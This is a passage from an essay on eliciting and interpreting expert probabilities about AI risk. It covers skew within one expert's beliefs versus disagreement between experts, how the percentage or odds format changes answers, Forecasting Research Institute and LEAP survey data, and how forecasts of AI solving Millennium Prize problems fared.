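The case against them is that a catastrophe by 2100 is a single event that will either happen or not. An expert with the weights above and an expert who simply says 10% should accept the same bets on it, and they will get the same score whatever happens, so no outcome can show that one described the uncertainty better. On this view, the 1%, 5% and 38% are only steps in the expert's reasoning, and asking for them in a survey encourages people to make up numbers.

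The case for them is strongest when similar events can recur. Suppose the question is about a serious AI accident, which could happen in any of the next ten years, with the same unknown probability each year. An expert who is sure that the probability is 10% sees a 65% chance of at least one accident in the decade. For the expert with the weights, the chance is

0.4 × 9.6% + 0.4 × 40.1% + 0.2 × 99.2% = 40%

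The two experts agree about the first year and disagree considerably about the decade.

The two experts also respond differently if an accident happens in the first year. The second expert should multiply the weight on each probability by that probability, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The new weights are 4%, 20% and 76%, so the second expert's estimate of the chance of an accident in the second year rises to 30%, while the first expert's stays at 10%.

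For a one-off event, the weights are easier to interpret if they refer to something that people will eventually observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The catastrophe in question was one in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The median expert's probabilities were:

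| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who also gives each scenario a probability has in effect stated a distribution over probabilities. By 2031 it should be fairly clear which scenario came true. Comparing the overall answer with the weighted average of the scenario answers is more exact than it was for growth forecasts, because a probability is already a mean. If someone says 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and something in between for moderate progress, no weights on the three scenarios can produce an overall answer of 15%.

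Asking for probabilities under named scenarios therefore seems better than asking for weights on bare probabilities. Even then, upper skew is weak evidence of a special worry about the worst case, because a probability of 5% can fall by at most 5 points but can rise by 95. The invented expert's percentile measure is (38 + 1 − 2 × 5) / 37 = 0.78. The measure falls to 0.20 if we first convert the probabilities to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no lower limit.

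### One expert's skew and disagreement between experts

Suppose that ten experts each give a single probability. Four say 1%, four say 5% and two say 38%. The median is 5% and the mean is 10%, the same as for the one expert with weights. But here the upper skew comes entirely from disagreement between the experts. None of them has said anything about skew, and each may be quite sure of their own figure.

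A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues had a similar pattern. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

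The median describes a typical respondent, since about half said 5% or less. The mean gives every respondent equal weight and depends heavily on the high answers. The lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27.4%. Either number is defensible as a single figure for the whole group. Neither shows whether any individual researcher has skewed beliefs, and the 11.2-point difference between them is not a gap in the sense used for forecasters.

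The same paper adapted the question for the audience at a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the bin from 40% to 60% and the mean was 50.5%, so the two were almost the same. The audience could still have disagreed widely. If a third had said 5%, a third 50% and a third 95%, both would have been 50%. Some people may also have chosen the middle bin because they had no idea, as Comerford found with answers of 50% in a household survey.

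The audience's much higher figures are hard to compare with the researchers'. The audience had chosen to attend the event, answered more than two years later, and picked a bin instead of typing a number. Their question also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development.

### Percentages, odds and comparison events

The format of the question can matter far more than the difference between a mean and a median. As part of its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time it first showed them ten events for comparison, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers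 were:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When the question asked for a percentage, the public's probability of AI-caused extinction was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38% and a little below the experts' 3%. When the question asked for odds, the public's probability was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'. Anyone comparing the public with experts has to decide which answer to believe, and possibly neither reflects a definite opinion.

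The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also added comparison events, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop. With odds, someone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning has to write a number above 300,000, whereas someone filling in a percentage may think of 1% as the smallest sensible answer. To separate the two effects, a survey could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds and show the comparison events to half of each group. The events would have to appear in the same format as the answer, so the percentage group would see 0.0003% for lightning.

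Research on how people perceive risks gives some support to the idea that the format itself affects answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and "5 in 100" as riskier than "1 in 20". If odds sound more alarming, someone who wants to express slight concern will choose a lower probability when answering in odds. This fits the direction of the result but is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

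Experts may be less susceptible because many have already settled on a figure, but the follow-up didn't test them or the superforecasters. The experts in the 2026 survey were at least willing to go well below 1%, with a median of 0.08% (1 in 1,250).

A survey that studies gaps between a respondent's single probability and the mean of their distribution has to ask for both in the same format. If it asks for the single probability as a percentage and the distribution as weights on "1 in 100", "1 in 10,000" and "1 in a million", the change of format alone could put the single probability far above the mean. For figures below 1%, the 2023 review suggests that frequencies may be clearer than percentages with decimals, and it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. An online form could show each answer in both formats, such as "0.2%, or 2 in 1,000", and let the respondent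 correct it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer a new set of questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

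For many numerical quantities, LEAP collects each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so an analyst can separate skew in each person's beliefs from disagreement between people. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives data on both for AI's share of US electricity use in 2030. The experts' median forecast was 7%. Their typical 25th and 75th percentiles were 4.5% and 12%, which gives a skew of 0.33 for a typical expert's beliefs, with the usual caution about group medians. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 5% to 10%, which gives a skew of 0.20 for the disagreement between experts.

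Across all questions of this kind, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. But for yes/no questions, we can't separate what forecasters believe from how sure they are of it, because each person gives only one probability.

One of LEAP's questions asked experts what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the paper's summary describes as a 23% chance of that scenario. But the answer is a forecast of a share of panelists, not a probability. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of them will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. Using the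 23% as a weight on the rapid scenario, in a calculation like the one for catastrophe, also mistakes the forecast share for a probability.

### The digital-minds survey and predictions of peers

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts' median probability that such a system would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

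Two other answers show how a distribution over probabilities can be skewed downward. The experts gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. Suppose one expert held both views. The chance of creating a digital mind is zero if they are impossible, so it must be 0.73 / 0.90, or about 81%, if they are possible. This expert's distribution therefore has 10% of its weight on 0% and 90% on 81%, with a mean of 73% and a median of 81%. An expert who ignored the possibility that digital minds are impossible would answer 81%, which is 8 percentage points above the mean.

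The survey also asked participants to predict their peers' median forecast. Researchers can check these predictions as soon as the survey closes, which is useful when the event may be decades away. But the predictions are not distributions over probabilities. If an expert gives digital minds a 20% chance by 2030 and expects a peer median of 10%, the difference shows only that the expert thinks colleagues are more sceptical.

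The 2022 tournament used the same device. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 varied with skill at predicting other people's answers. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best gave a 0.4% chance of extinction, and the fifth who predicted worst gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people with low estimates may understand their opponents' arguments better.

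A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 32% and expected others to give similar estimates would have been badly wrong about them, while someone who did the same at 1% would have been nearly right. The results could therefore look like this even if neither person understood the other side, and they don't show who is right about extinction.

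### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The 277 experts answered for each of three deadlines. The last column applies the percentile measure to the quartiles of their answers.

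| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Skew across experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | +0.18 |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | +0.50 |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | −0.18 |

The quartiles come from different experts' answers, so it would be wrong to say that the typical expert put the probability for 2030 between 10% and 50%. The skew also changes sign once the median is above 50%, as expected on a scale bounded by 0% and 100%.

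AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A group of 10,000 AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians, had found it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and specialists certified it with the proof checker Lean the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

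In ordinary terms, the answer to LEAP's question is yes, but the formal rules are narrower. They require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would have been unlikely without it. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves to no.

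The Riemann proof should easily meet the standard for assistance. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge said Claude often "outpaced" him, and that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find the proof. The Navier–Stokes case is more debatable. According to Scientific American, the problem as written is solved, but the method relies on an element that many experts don't imagine as part of the problem, so some may call the solution a loophole.

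The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof, and its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Some LEAP experts with low forecasts had cited the two-year rule as a reason the 2027 and 2030 deadlines were almost impossible to meet. LEAP's criteria don't mention the prize, so these experts may have answered a harder question than the one LEAP asked. Their low forecasts partly reflect doubts about procedure, so they may have misjudged AI's mathematical ability by less than it seems in light of the proofs.

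Other forecasters answered a harder question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). It requires the AI system to operate independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician directed, like Alpöge's, may not count. The 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of meeting these conditions before 2030, slightly higher than LEAP's median for an easier condition with a deadline a year later. The difference must come from the people or the timing, since the wording should have made the Metaculus forecast lower.

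### What one outcome can show

The outcome favours the LEAP experts who gave high probabilities. An expert who said 50% for 2030 has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.81 for one who said 10%. The first expert also gave the event five times the probability that the second did, so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now trust the first about five times as much on this kind of question, if nothing else distinguishes them.

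But the expert who said 10% may still be well calibrated, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It would take nearly 200 independent events to distinguish a forecaster whose 5% events happen 5% of the time from one whose 5% events happen 10% of the time. The two proofs count as only one test of the LEAP forecast, because the question asked only for at least one solution and both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics.

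It would also be unfair to judge the panel on a question people remember for its surprising answer. An analyst should either score every question or choose which ones to score before knowing the outcomes.

### The wider record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides a broader test, covering 169 participants in the 2022 tournament and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did better than the public. However, AI models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated this progress most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

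One-year forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts of the best scores on several tests with the results. For FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low.

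Most of these errors are in the same direction, which is a reason to suspect that forecasts of AI capabilities tend to be too cautious. The errors are not independent, though, because one unexpectedly good year for AI raises the scores on every test. And because they are errors in predicted scores, they don't show how often events happen when forecasters give them a 10% chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration.

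The record gives little support for concluding that forecasts of catastrophe are also too low. Karger compared the third of tournament participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their median forecasts on short-run questions were hardly different. If both groups predict the same test scores for 2025, the actual scores can't be evidence for one group's view of extinction over the other's. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes capable, including whether governments will regulate it and whether developers can keep it under control. Questions about those later developments would better distinguish the groups.

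Questions about AI events also need careful wording. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because the models were already public. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene early was right about their willingness to act but gets no credit for it yet.
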